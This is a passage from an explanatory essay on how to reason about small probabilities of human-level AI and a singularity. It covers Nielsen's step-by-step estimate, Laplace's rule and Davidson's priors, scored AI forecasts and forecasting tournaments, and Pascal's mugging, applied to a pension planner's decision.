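Nielsen then asks what range of values a reasonable person could hold for each factor. He would find it hard to take seriously anyone who put p(A) at 0.01, because that would require a deep insight into how human thought works and how it differs from computing, which he thinks nobody has. The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that intelligence may depend on quantum effects, but Nielsen expects that Penrose would admit his reasoning is speculative.

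Nielsen considers an estimate of 0.99 equally overconfident. Some unknown physical effect might make intelligent machines extraordinarily hard to build, and there is at least a few per cent chance that civilisation will suffer a major setback within a century. He therefore allows 0.1 to 0.9 for each of the first two factors and 0.2 to 0.9 for the third. He also gives narrower ranges for people with more moderate views.

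| | p(A) | p(B given A) | p(C given B) | Singularity within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sceptical | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Moderate, low end | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2% |
| Moderate, high end | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51% |
| Most enthusiastic | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |

Nielsen finds the lowest figure the most striking. Even someone who takes the most sceptical position he considers reasonable at every step arrives at one in 500, which he thinks is starting to be a serious possibility. But the pension planner's scheme runs for only 40 of the 100 years. If the most sceptical person spread the probability evenly over the century, the probability for those 40 years would be 0.08 per cent, or one in 1,250.

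Nielsen was writing in about 2011. Someone who now thought human-level machines were at least 50 per cent likely within a century, but kept his other two minimum values, would have a floor of 1 per cent.

### The teapot and the extra steps

One of Nielsen's readers worried that his method would give a respectable probability to every "tea-cup in the sky" that nobody could rule out. Nielsen thought it very unlikely that a teacup had ever orbited the Earth, but he put the chance above one in a million because astronauts take personal belongings with them. He thought a teapot orbiting Saturn, a variation on an example of Bertrand Russell's, was a better test. Only a few spacecraft have gone to Saturn, and engineers control their weight so tightly that they would notice a hidden teapot before launch or when the craft adjusted its position on the way, so Nielsen would rather buy a lottery ticket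 than bet on the teapot.

He replies that his minimum of 0.1 doesn't apply to everything. We can give the teapot a tiny probability because we know how objects get to Saturn. To give human-level machines an equally tiny probability, we would need comparable knowledge of what would prevent them.

Another reader objected to the number of steps. Between B and C, he added the condition that the machines take an interest in the physical world instead of retreating into virtual worlds of their own. If this step and the next each have a minimum probability of 0.2, their combined minimum is 0.04, whereas Nielsen had used 0.2. The minimum probability of a singularity then falls from 0.2 to 0.04 per cent. If the added step had a minimum of 0.1, the result would be 0.02 per cent. The reader later proposed a chain of seven steps that he considered independent. With a minimum of 0.1 for each step, the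 minimum probability of a singularity would be one in ten million.

Nielsen answered that splitting a step can't change its probability. If he thinks p(C given B) is at least 0.2, the probabilities of any smaller steps between B and C must multiply to at least 0.2. He also thought the longer chain led to absurd conclusions. Part of it implied that if someone designed a working AI, there was about a 99 per cent chance that nobody would put it into operation. While preparing the essay, Nielsen had tried several finer divisions of his own, and he could not get p(A) much below 0.1 without an implausible assumption.

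Nielsen is right about the mathematics, but the reader found a weakness in the method. A rule that no step may fall below 0.1 gives different results for three steps and for ten, so it can't apply at every level of detail. If step A has a minimum of 0.1 and someone splits it into three equally probable parts, each part needs a minimum of about 0.46 to keep A's minimum at 0.1. Nielsen has to decide which division gets the minimum of 0.1, and he can't decide that from ignorance, just as we couldn't use ignorance to decide how many families of futures to count. He defends his choice by examining what the alternatives would imply. This is a good approach, but it relies on knowledge about how people develop and use technology.

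### The conjunction fallacy and its opposite

Adding a detail to a story often makes it more convincing but can never make it more probable. "Engineers build a thinking machine" is at least as probable as "scientists map the brain in full detail and engineers use the map to build a thinking machine", because the first claim is true whenever the second is. The second may still sound more likely. Judging a combination of claims to be more probable than one of those claims alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

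Nielsen's formula guards against this mistake, because every step appears as a separate factor that can only lower the total, but it also encourages the opposite mistake. Suppose the evidence justifies 0.95 for each of a forecast's seven steps. The chance of all seven is then about 70 per cent. A cautious person who lowers each step to 0.8 gets 21 per cent, and she may never notice that her caution has compounded. A reader of Nielsen's essay made a similar point and recommended asking people directly for the probability of the whole scenario.

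The Uncertain Future recommends estimating a probability both directly and step by step. If a person's two estimates differ wildly, at least one of them is wrong, and she can look for the reason. Estimating step by step also helps two people find exactly where they disagree.

Each factor must be an estimate of how probable the step would be if the earlier steps had happened. A sceptic who doubts that machines will ever match people may doubt for the same reason that they could improve themselves. But when she estimates p(B given A), she has to imagine that engineers have already built human-level machines and that her first doubt was mistaken. If she counts the same doubt against both steps, her final estimate will be too low.

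The product can also leave out other routes to a transformed economy. Nielsen's C requires rapid self-improvement, but one reader noted that human-level software could have much of the same impact because people could copy it quickly and run it faster. Nielsen agreed that such a world would be remarkable. The planner should not use 0.2 per cent as the floor for such a transformation, since the economy could change radically without B.

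### Laplace's rule

Another approach starts from a fact that nobody disputes: people have been trying to build human-level machines for decades and have not succeeded. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases. He imagined someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace assumed that the sun has some fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and treated every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely to begin with. The probability that the sun will rise tomorrow is then

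(N + 1) / (N + 2)

This equals the proportion of sunrises in the record after adding two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) applied Laplace's rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI research began in earnest in 1956, so by the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. The rule then gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021, and about a 20 per cent chance by 2036.

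Davidson thinks these figures are too high. Before any research had taken place, the rule would have given researchers a 50 per cent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. The figures also depend on the unit of time. The ten-year chance falls to 83 per cent if someone counts in two-year periods and rises to 99 per cent if she counts in months. The probability assigned under ignorance again depends on how someone divides things up, this time into periods rather than possibilities.

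### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson replaces Laplace's first-year chance of 1/2 with a lower one based on how long other ambitious projects have taken. He calls the result a semi-informative prior because it uses general knowledge about research but no details about progress in AI.

If the first-year chance is 1/a, the chance of success in the year after n failures is 1/(a + n). The chance of another failure is therefore (a + n − 1)/(a + n), and the chance of failing again the year after that is (a + n)/(a + n + 1). When we multiply m of these fractions together, almost everything cancels, leaving (a + n − 1)/(a + n + m − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of success within m more years:

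m / (a + n + m − 1)

Someone who starts with a first-year chance of 1/300 gives success an even chance of happening within the first 299 years. The table is based on 70 years of failure, from 1956 to 2026.

| First-year chance | First 10 years of research | Next 10 years, after 70 failures | Next 40 years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12.3% | 36% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% | 19% |
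| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 3.6% |

Seventy years of failure greatly lower the probability of AGI for someone who began with Laplace's optimism, but barely change it for someone who began at 1/1000. Davidson's calculation shows that researchers' long lack of success is a weak argument that AGI must be far off. Anyone who gives AGI a very low chance in the coming decades must have expected from the beginning that it would take many centuries, and needs a reason for that expectation.

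Davidson takes his own starting figures from four comparisons:

- He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved, with a median time of 75 years. He allows for the fact that a list of successes leaves out the failures, and settles on about 1/300 as a conservative estimate.
- Scientists are always pursuing several transformative technologies at once, but few of these arrive in any decade. He infers that the first-year chance for any one of them should be below 1/100.
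- Technologies have transformed work and society perhaps twice in history, which suggests a chance below 1/130.
- Mathematicians solve a notable open conjecture with a probability of about 1/170 a year. He considers this his best data but his least relevant comparison.

He favours a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, centred on 1/300, but he calls all four arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. Such a difference could change what the pension planner should do. At 1/300, the chance of AGI within 40 years is 9.8 per cent, just below her threshold of 10 per cent. At 1/100, it is almost 20 per cent.

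The choice of start date also affects the result. People have tried to automate their work since ancient times, so a sceptic might start counting failures in 5000 BC. With a first-year chance of 1/300, that would reduce the probability of AGI between 2020 and 2036 from 4.2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. Davidson replies that a year of ancient history contained far less technological progress than a modern year and should count for far less.

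The same reasoning can also raise the estimate. If the chance of reaching AGI depends on the amount of research rather than the passing of time, recent years should count for more than the 1950s, because the number of AI researchers and the computing power they use have grown fast. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 rises from 4 per cent to 8 if he measures effort by researchers' working years, and to 15 if he measures it by computing power. He combines these approaches, allows for some chance that AGI is impossible, and arrives at 8 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent.

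A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the method, called it useless, objecting that a "first trial" of building AGI is not a clear-cut event and has no sensible probability. Davidson agrees that research is not really a series of separate attempts with the same chance of success, but argues that the model only has to give a reasonable spread of probability over the total time AGI might take. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower probabilities in the early years, but after a few decades they agreed with his simpler model to within a factor of two.

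### What the priors leave out

Davidson asks what a person should believe if she had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only a yearly report on how much effort researchers were making and whether they had built AGI. She would know nothing about what AI systems could do. Davidson leaves that evidence out because he wants a starting point that people can adjust later.

The exclusion can have odd results. Davidson calculated that if researchers had still not built AGI by the end of 2025, his estimate for 2036 would fall from 8.0 to 4.6 per cent. The years from 2021 to 2025 therefore count as five more failures in his framework, even though AI systems improved enough in that time that they now do part of the work of AI research. Anyone who used 4.6 per cent as a final answer would ignore the most important evidence from those years.

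She should instead update the prior. Suppose she thinks that recent progress is ten times as likely if AGI is coming within ten years as if it isn't. The table's 2.6 per cent then becomes about 21 per cent, and its 0.9 per cent becomes about 9 per cent. The factor of ten is illustrative, and people disagree about the real factor at least as much as about the prior.

Davidson says his research made him more suspicious of priors that appeal to simplicity or symmetry. He gives the example of someone who sees that a building has stood for a month and concludes that it will probably stand for about another month. This follows from Laplace's rule, but anyone who knows about buildings can make a better estimate. Davidson recommends basing priors on knowledge of comparable cases wherever possible, even loosely related ones, instead of on ignorance.

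### One chance in a million

Some sceptics would consider all these figures far too high. They might put the chance of human-level machines this century at one in a million.

People who make claims like this are usually overconfident. Nielsen cites a 1960 experiment in which people estimated how likely they were to spell words correctly. When they said they were 100 per cent certain, they were right only 80 per cent of the time. Most people have had far more practice at spelling than at predicting technology.

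A person who gives a scenario a one-in-a-million chance is making a claim about her own reliability. If she made a million different predictions with that much confidence, she should expect only one of them to be wrong. Stating them all at one a minute, eight hours a day, would take her nearly six years.

She also has to allow for mistakes in her reasoning. Suppose her argument, if sound, puts the chance of human-level machines at one in a million. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and the chance of such machines would then be 10 per cent, her overall probability should be about one in a thousand. Almost all of that probability comes from the possibility of a mistake.

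Her figure also commits her to very low probabilities for every possible route. She might think, for example, that scientists have a 5 per cent chance of learning to copy a human brain into a computer this century, and that such a copy would have a 10 per cent chance of thinking as well as the original. Together, these imply a probability of 0.5 per cent, which is 5,000 times her figure.

A probability of one in a million is sometimes justified. A person can assign it to a single ticket in a million-ticket lottery because she knows how the lottery works. A long record can also be enough. If 10,000 thoroughly checked mathematical theorems have each stood for a century and none has turned out to be false, their combined record is a million years. Laplace's rule then gives a chance of about one in a million that a particular theorem will be found false next year.

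Very specific stories can also deserve tiny probabilities, since every uncertain step makes them less likely. "Machines will match people at most intellectual work this century" is a much broader claim, and nobody has a reliable theory or a long enough record to justify giving it a tiny probability.

This argument doesn't refute a sceptic who says 1 per cent, and it counts equally against an enthusiast who says 99.9999 per cent. It also doesn't justify raising a probability just to be safe. The Uncertain Future says that people should act cautiously but state their most accurate estimate.

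The website also compares starting with too high a probability to starting with too low a one. Someone who gives a scenario a 5 per cent chance and later learns that it was never going to happen has no cause for alarm, because she already thought it was 95 per cent likely not to happen. Moving from one in a million to 5 per cent would be much more worrying. A person's present credence should equal the average of the credences she expects to have after learning more, so someone who starts at one in a million should see at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 5 per cent. If she thinks an AI system is more likely than that to do something in the next few years that would raise her credence to 5 per cent, her credence is already too low.

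## What past forecasts of radical change show

A planner who can't settle on a prior by reasoning might look at who has been right before. If people who dismissed far-fetched futures were nearly always right, she could lean towards the sceptics. Both sides have made famous errors, so anecdotes won't decide the question. Researchers have collected old predictions about AI and scored the forecasts from a large tournament.

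### Good and Vinge

Good wrote in 1965 that people would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. How much this counts against him depends on the probability he had in mind. If it was 51 per cent, he gave a 49 per cent chance to what happened. A sceptic who put the probability of such a machine at 5 per cent would have given a 95 per cent chance to what happened, so the outcome favours the sceptic by only 1.9 to 1. If Good meant 90 per cent, it favours the sceptic by 9.5 to 1.

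Vinge was more careful about dates. He wrote "within thirty years", but because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, he also gave a window of 2005 to 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a machine that surpassed people in general intelligence, but the window runs until 2030.

Vinge had also said that hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s if he had badly underestimated the brain's computing power. But by Thorstad's figures, chip capacity kept doubling about every two years until 2014, so Vinge was right about hardware, on which he had largely based his date. He had also warned that the software would probably involve many false starts, and would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

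### Rutherford's "moonshine"

The best-known error by a sceptic concerns atomic power. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, gave a talk on turning one element into another. The physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (Backreaction, 2011) quotes the next day's *Times*, in which he called the hope of getting useful power from such changes "moonshine".

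The physicist Leo Szilard thought about the remark as he walked through London that autumn. He recalls in *England 1933* that it suddenly occurred to him how a nuclear chain reaction might release energy on an industrial scale. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938. Wartime research on chain reactions then produced nuclear weapons, and in 1951 a reactor generated electricity, as Europhysics News (2011) recounts.

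Rutherford had met similar disbelief himself. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), *Nature*'s report of the meeting, the physicist Lord Kelvin said in 1907 that he had read Rutherford's book on radioactivity and was still not convinced that elements could change into one another.

In context, Rutherford's remark was more reasonable than it sounds. He was discussing reactions that physicists set off by firing protons at atoms, and he was right that on average this would consume more energy than it released. Another published version limits the remark to the means and knowledge available at the time. A chain reaction avoids this problem because each reaction sets off others. Rutherford's argument about the method he knew did not support the broader conclusion people remember, that no method could work.

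The historian John Jenkin doubts that Rutherford believed what he said. According to the blog Backreaction, Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might make atomic energy usable and deliberately played down the prospect to delay a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also reports that Rutherford feared the energy might be released before people had learned to live in peace. One of the blog's readers objected that few scientists would suppress a huge discovery for such a reason. If Jenkin is right, we can't infer from the remark how likely Rutherford thought usable atomic energy was, and we shouldn't count it as a sceptic's failed forecast.

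### Why remembered cases are a biased sample

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, quote a Boeing engineer who said nobody would ever build an aircraft bigger than one that held ten people. People repeat the remark because it turned out to be so wrong. If experts dismissed 1,000 wild proposals over a century and were right about 990, a book of famous blunders would contain only the other ten. Its readers might wrongly conclude that expert scepticism is worthless.

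Visionaries benefit from the same kind of selection. Shortly before his walk, Szilard had read *The World Set Free*, a novel in which H. G. Wells imagined atomic energy and atomic bombs. It hadn't occurred to him that any of this might come true. Wells looks less like a prophet when we also count his stories about a time machine and an invasion from Mars.

Published forecasts about AI are a biased sample too. According to AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, they probably lean towards early dates because optimists are more likely to become AI experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. A survey avoids the publication bias because it also includes people who would never have published a prediction. The AI pioneer Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, and most apparently didn't expect human-level AI by 2014. They were right, but they are less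 well known than the few enthusiasts of the period who promised it much sooner.

Timing also biases the record of failed forecasts. A prediction of human-level AI by 2000 had failed by 2001, but a prediction that it will arrive in 2150 can be shown to be too late only if it arrives sooner. Until human-level AI arrives, every dated forecast that has failed will have been too early, even if most of the forecasts still open are too late.

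### A database of AI predictions

Armstrong and Sotala studied a much larger set of predictions than the few famous ones. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave dates for human-level machines. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the named year if the forecaster gave a year with a 50 per cent chance. He had to use judgement for phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean either a range or a final date.

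The predictions disagreed widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Armstrong and Sotala used them to test two popular theories. The data didn't support one of these, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The other theory, that forecasters always predict human-level AI in about twenty years, fit the data better. About a third of the predicted dates were 16 to 25 years after the forecast, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

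Someone can rationally keep predicting that human-level AI is twenty years away. If it had a constant 3.4 per cent chance of arriving each year, the median wait would be about twenty years however long people had already waited. But someone who held this view in 1960 would have seen only about a 10 per cent chance that it would still not have arrived by 2026. She should now suspect that the yearly chance was lower than she thought, at least for most of that time.

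Armstrong and Sotala had theoretical reasons to expect poor forecasts of AI. Experts tend to do well when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, and people who predict when AI will arrive can do neither. They also distinguished work that needs only more effort from work that needs a new idea. A manager can often estimate how long a familiar kind of project will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Forecasters who expect AI as soon as computers reach a certain speed assume that it needs no new ideas, and many gave no argument for this.

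Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was based on a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explained that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at a prediction, and they agreed with Grace. Kurzweil, Good and several others had appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

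Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's background.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

These groups differ considerably, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The people building general AI were the most optimistic. They may know more than the others, or optimists may be more likely to choose that career, and the table doesn't show which. Correcting the misread column doesn't change the finding that forecasters disagree widely.

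Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh later examined five famous predictions in detail, including the plans for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, and criticisms of AI by the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that predictions of every kind should express more uncertainty. This gives the planner a reason to widen her range of dates in both directions rather than move the whole range later.

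### The persuasion tournament

A forecasting tournament avoids some of these biases, because the organisers choose the questions in advance and score everyone's answers, memorable or not. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 80 experts on threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

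The two groups disagreed not only about AI but also about the chance of a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and the chance of extinction from any cause. The median estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
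| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the gap between the groups persisted through four months of discussion, even though the organisers rewarded participants for sharing their best arguments. If the groups had disagreed only because each knew facts that the other didn't, sharing those facts should have narrowed the gap. They probably disagreed about how much weight the same arguments deserved.

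Some of the researchers had seen the limits of tournaments beforehand. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned that feedback on the accuracy of existential risk forecasts comes slowly, and that it is hard to find short-term questions whose answers reveal much about the long run.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

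| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts had given these outcomes a probability of 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. If the four results were independent, we could divide the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row and multiply the four ratios, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results reflect the rapid improvement of large language models. If we treat them as a single surprise and compare the averages, they favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. The strength of the evidence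 is probably somewhere between these figures.

On two questions about green technology, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters and were further from the truth. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. So the planner can't infer from the AI results that technology in general moves faster than cautious people expect.

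Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters, and both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Yet the typical participant failed to beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, but it didn't beat extending the trend either.

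According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the simple methods did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or improbable events that didn't happen. Such methods look good in any period without an abrupt change, including the years just before one. A pension planner who extrapolates from the last few decades can therefore learn little from their success over three years about whether an abrupt change will come within 40.

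### Current forecasts of AGI

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched a panel of 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, whom it planned to survey roughly once a month. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts' figures imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

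The panel counts a machine as AGI only if it does better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A machine that could do most office work about as well as the average employee would not meet this definition, but it could still overturn the assumptions behind a pension scheme. The planner should therefore not treat 2050 as the panel's date for a transformed economy.

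These forecasters may also be repeating the mistake of 2022. The institute said in another report in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

### From test scores to a singularity

The forecasters underestimated how soon language models would do well in exams and competitions. This doesn't mean they underestimated the chance of a singularity by a similar factor, because a model can win a gold medal in mathematics without speeding up research enough to sustain an intelligence explosion.

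Suppose the planner gives a 10 per cent chance to a transformed economy within 40 years. If she thinks the results were twice as likely in a world heading for that transformation as in one that isn't, she should raise her estimate to about 18 per cent. If she thinks language models would have improved this much in either world, her estimate should stay near 10 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on 38 short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. With so few questions, luck explains much of the difference between people's scores, so a real connection could be hard to detect. For now, following the most accurate short-term forecasters can't settle how likely a disaster is, because some of them expect one and others don't.

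Some questions that close in 2030 are more relevant to her scheme. Participants also forecast the share of people in rich countries who have or want a job, and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. She could learn more about wages and savings from large, unexpected changes in these numbers than from another exam result.

### Why the record can't settle small probabilities

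Suppose that two people look back at 20 far-fetched scenarios, none of which happened. One thinks that each had a 1 per cent chance, and the other thinks that each had a 5 per cent chance. If the scenarios were independent, the probability that none would happen is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82 on the first view, and 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36 on the second.

The 20 non-events therefore favour the lower figure by about 2.3 to 1. Someone who first thought the two views equally likely should still give the 5 per cent view a 30 per cent chance of being right. If exactly one of the 20 scenarios had happened, the evidence would have favoured the higher figure by about the same ratio.

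Smaller probabilities are even harder to tell apart. The next table shows how many independent scenarios would have to fail to occur before the evidence favoured the lower probability by 20 to 1.

| Lower figure | Higher figure | Non-events needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 73 |
| 0.1% | 1% | about 330 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | about 3,300 |

The historical record doesn't contain 3,300 independent scenarios of radical change, and the scenarios it does contain often overlap. The 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database were all about human-level AI, so they are closer to one independent failure than to 15. If 20 scenarios would all happen or all fail together, their failure would favour a probability of 1 per cent over one of 5 per cent by only 1.04 to 1.

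Waiting for the tournament's long-term questions to close would not help much either in showing which group forecast better. The experts gave extinction by 2100 a 6 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent. If humanity survives until then, 78 years after the tournament, that outcome will favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 0.99 to 0.94, or about 1.05 to 1. Extinction would favour the experts, but nobody would be left to use that evidence.

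An event that people would survive to observe can be much more informative. One tournament question is whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't.

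## How much weight a small probability should carry in a decision

People routinely insure against a 1 per cent chance of disaster. If a family's £300,000 house has a 1 per cent chance of burning down during the mortgage, their expected loss is £3,000. The pension planner's £1 million precaution would save her scheme £100 million in a transformed economy, so it breaks even if that economy has a 1 per cent chance of arriving. At Nielsen's floor of 0.2 per cent, the precaution would be worth up to £200,000.

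At a probability of one in a quadrillion (10^−15), a £1 million precaution would have to prevent a loss of £10^21 to break even, which is more than ten million years of the world's present output. No pension scheme has that much to lose, so such a probability can matter only to someone who counts a far larger stake, such as everyone who might ever live.

Critics sometimes dismiss any argument about an unlikely disaster as a Pascal's wager. *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs* argues that an estimate giving current work on AI safety a 7 per cent chance of making the difference is far too high to count as one. The physicist Enrico Fermi once called a nuclear chain reaction a remote possibility and explained that he meant 10 per cent. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent wasn't remote if people might die of it. *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's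 Wager is Even Worse* argues that Fermi's estimate should not have been as low as 10 per cent. The post also suggests that if he had foreseen Rabi's answer, he would have said 1 per cent, or whatever number let him dismiss the possibility.

### Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs whatever a person gives up by believing in God. One reply is that there are countless possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, so the infinite rewards cancel out.

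Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) replaces the infinite stakes of Pascal's wager with finite ones. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

The stranger's story is absurd, but its probability can't easily shrink as fast as its stake grows. Even if a theory's prior probability halves with each extra bit needed to state it, adding an arrow to 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few bits and makes the number vastly larger. Yudkowsky imagines a probability written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 still gives, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

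Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than give the stranger five dollars, but he couldn't satisfactorily explain what was wrong with the calculation. He worried about an AI programmed to reason this way, because it would have no instinct to dismiss the stranger.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, gives the stranger smaller numbers and a more willing victim. Pascal values 2,000 happy days exactly twice as much as 1,000, and the ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. The mugger, who has forgotten his gun, claims to come from the Seventh Dimension. Pascal puts the chance that he has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for the wallet. Pascal's expected gain, in happy days, is

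10^−16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99

He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

Pascal had reasoned better earlier in the conversation. He gave the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of repaying ten times the wallet's contents, but a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times the contents, because he doubted that the man had so much money. If his credence in a promise of N happy days had always stayed below 1/N, no promise could have tempted him. His mistake was to state one probability for every promise, "however extravagantly generous", because the mugger could then choose the number of days.

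Explaining why a credence should fall that fast is harder. Some readers of Yudkowsky's post thought the possibilities cancel out, since paying the stranger might be just as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them. Others answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, and that with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake the slightest imbalance is enough to favor paying.

Hanson suggested a reason why the probability should fall as the stake grows. If one person's choice decides the fate of N people, hardly anyone can be that person, so you should give yourself only about a 1/N chance of being the one, which cancels the size of the stake. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who reasoned this way would have to reject every theory that let them affect vast numbers of people, even after seeing overwhelming evidence for it.

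In later versions of Pascal's mugging, the mugger doesn't need to claim magical powers. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour's mugger asks for a pint in a quiet pub, appealing to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and to the minute chance that an everyday act will change it.

### Szabo's warning

*Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes the computer scientist's warning against movements that ask people to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes with very large consequences. Szabo thinks people fall for such arguments in real life. In his example, someone who sees a one in 1,000 chance of winning $1 billion concludes that it is worth almost $1 million of effort. But low probabilities in ordinary life usually come from poor evidence rather than from a lottery with known odds.

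Szabo sees three problems with this. People with poor evidence can't tell a probability of one in 1,000 from one in a billion. They know just as little about the consequences, so their efforts to prevent a disaster may cause one. And believers often can't name an affordable test that would change their minds.

Szabo's first point, that new evidence is about as likely to raise such a probability by some factor as to lower it by the same factor, is weaker than it looks. Suppose the planner's estimate is 0.1 per cent, and she thinks further study is equally likely to move it to 1 per cent or to 0.01 per cent. The average is about 0.5 per cent, so by her own reasoning her present estimate is too low. It is right only if the downward move is ten times as likely as the upward one. Szabo adds that downward moves are more likely, given how freely people imagine disasters and windfalls, but the imbalance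 would have to be large to justify ignoring a chance of one in 1,000.

Szabo's warning is hard to apply. His list of suspected scams includes molecular nanotechnology and solar power satellites built from lunar material, but also disasters caused by global warming, which Nordmann uses as his example of a well-supported forecast.

Szabo was thinking partly of people who warned about a singularity. A reader of the LessWrong discussion replied that the Singularity Institute, a research group that sought donations to make AI safe, considered the danger quite probable and had rejected Pascal's kind of argument. Another reader answered that a donor also needs a decent chance that the group's work will avert the danger. If a disaster has a 10 per cent chance of happening and a donation lowers that chance by one in a billion, the donor is relying on a tiny probability even though the disaster is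 fairly likely. A third reader added that a danger isn't necessarily hard to influence just because it is large.

### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

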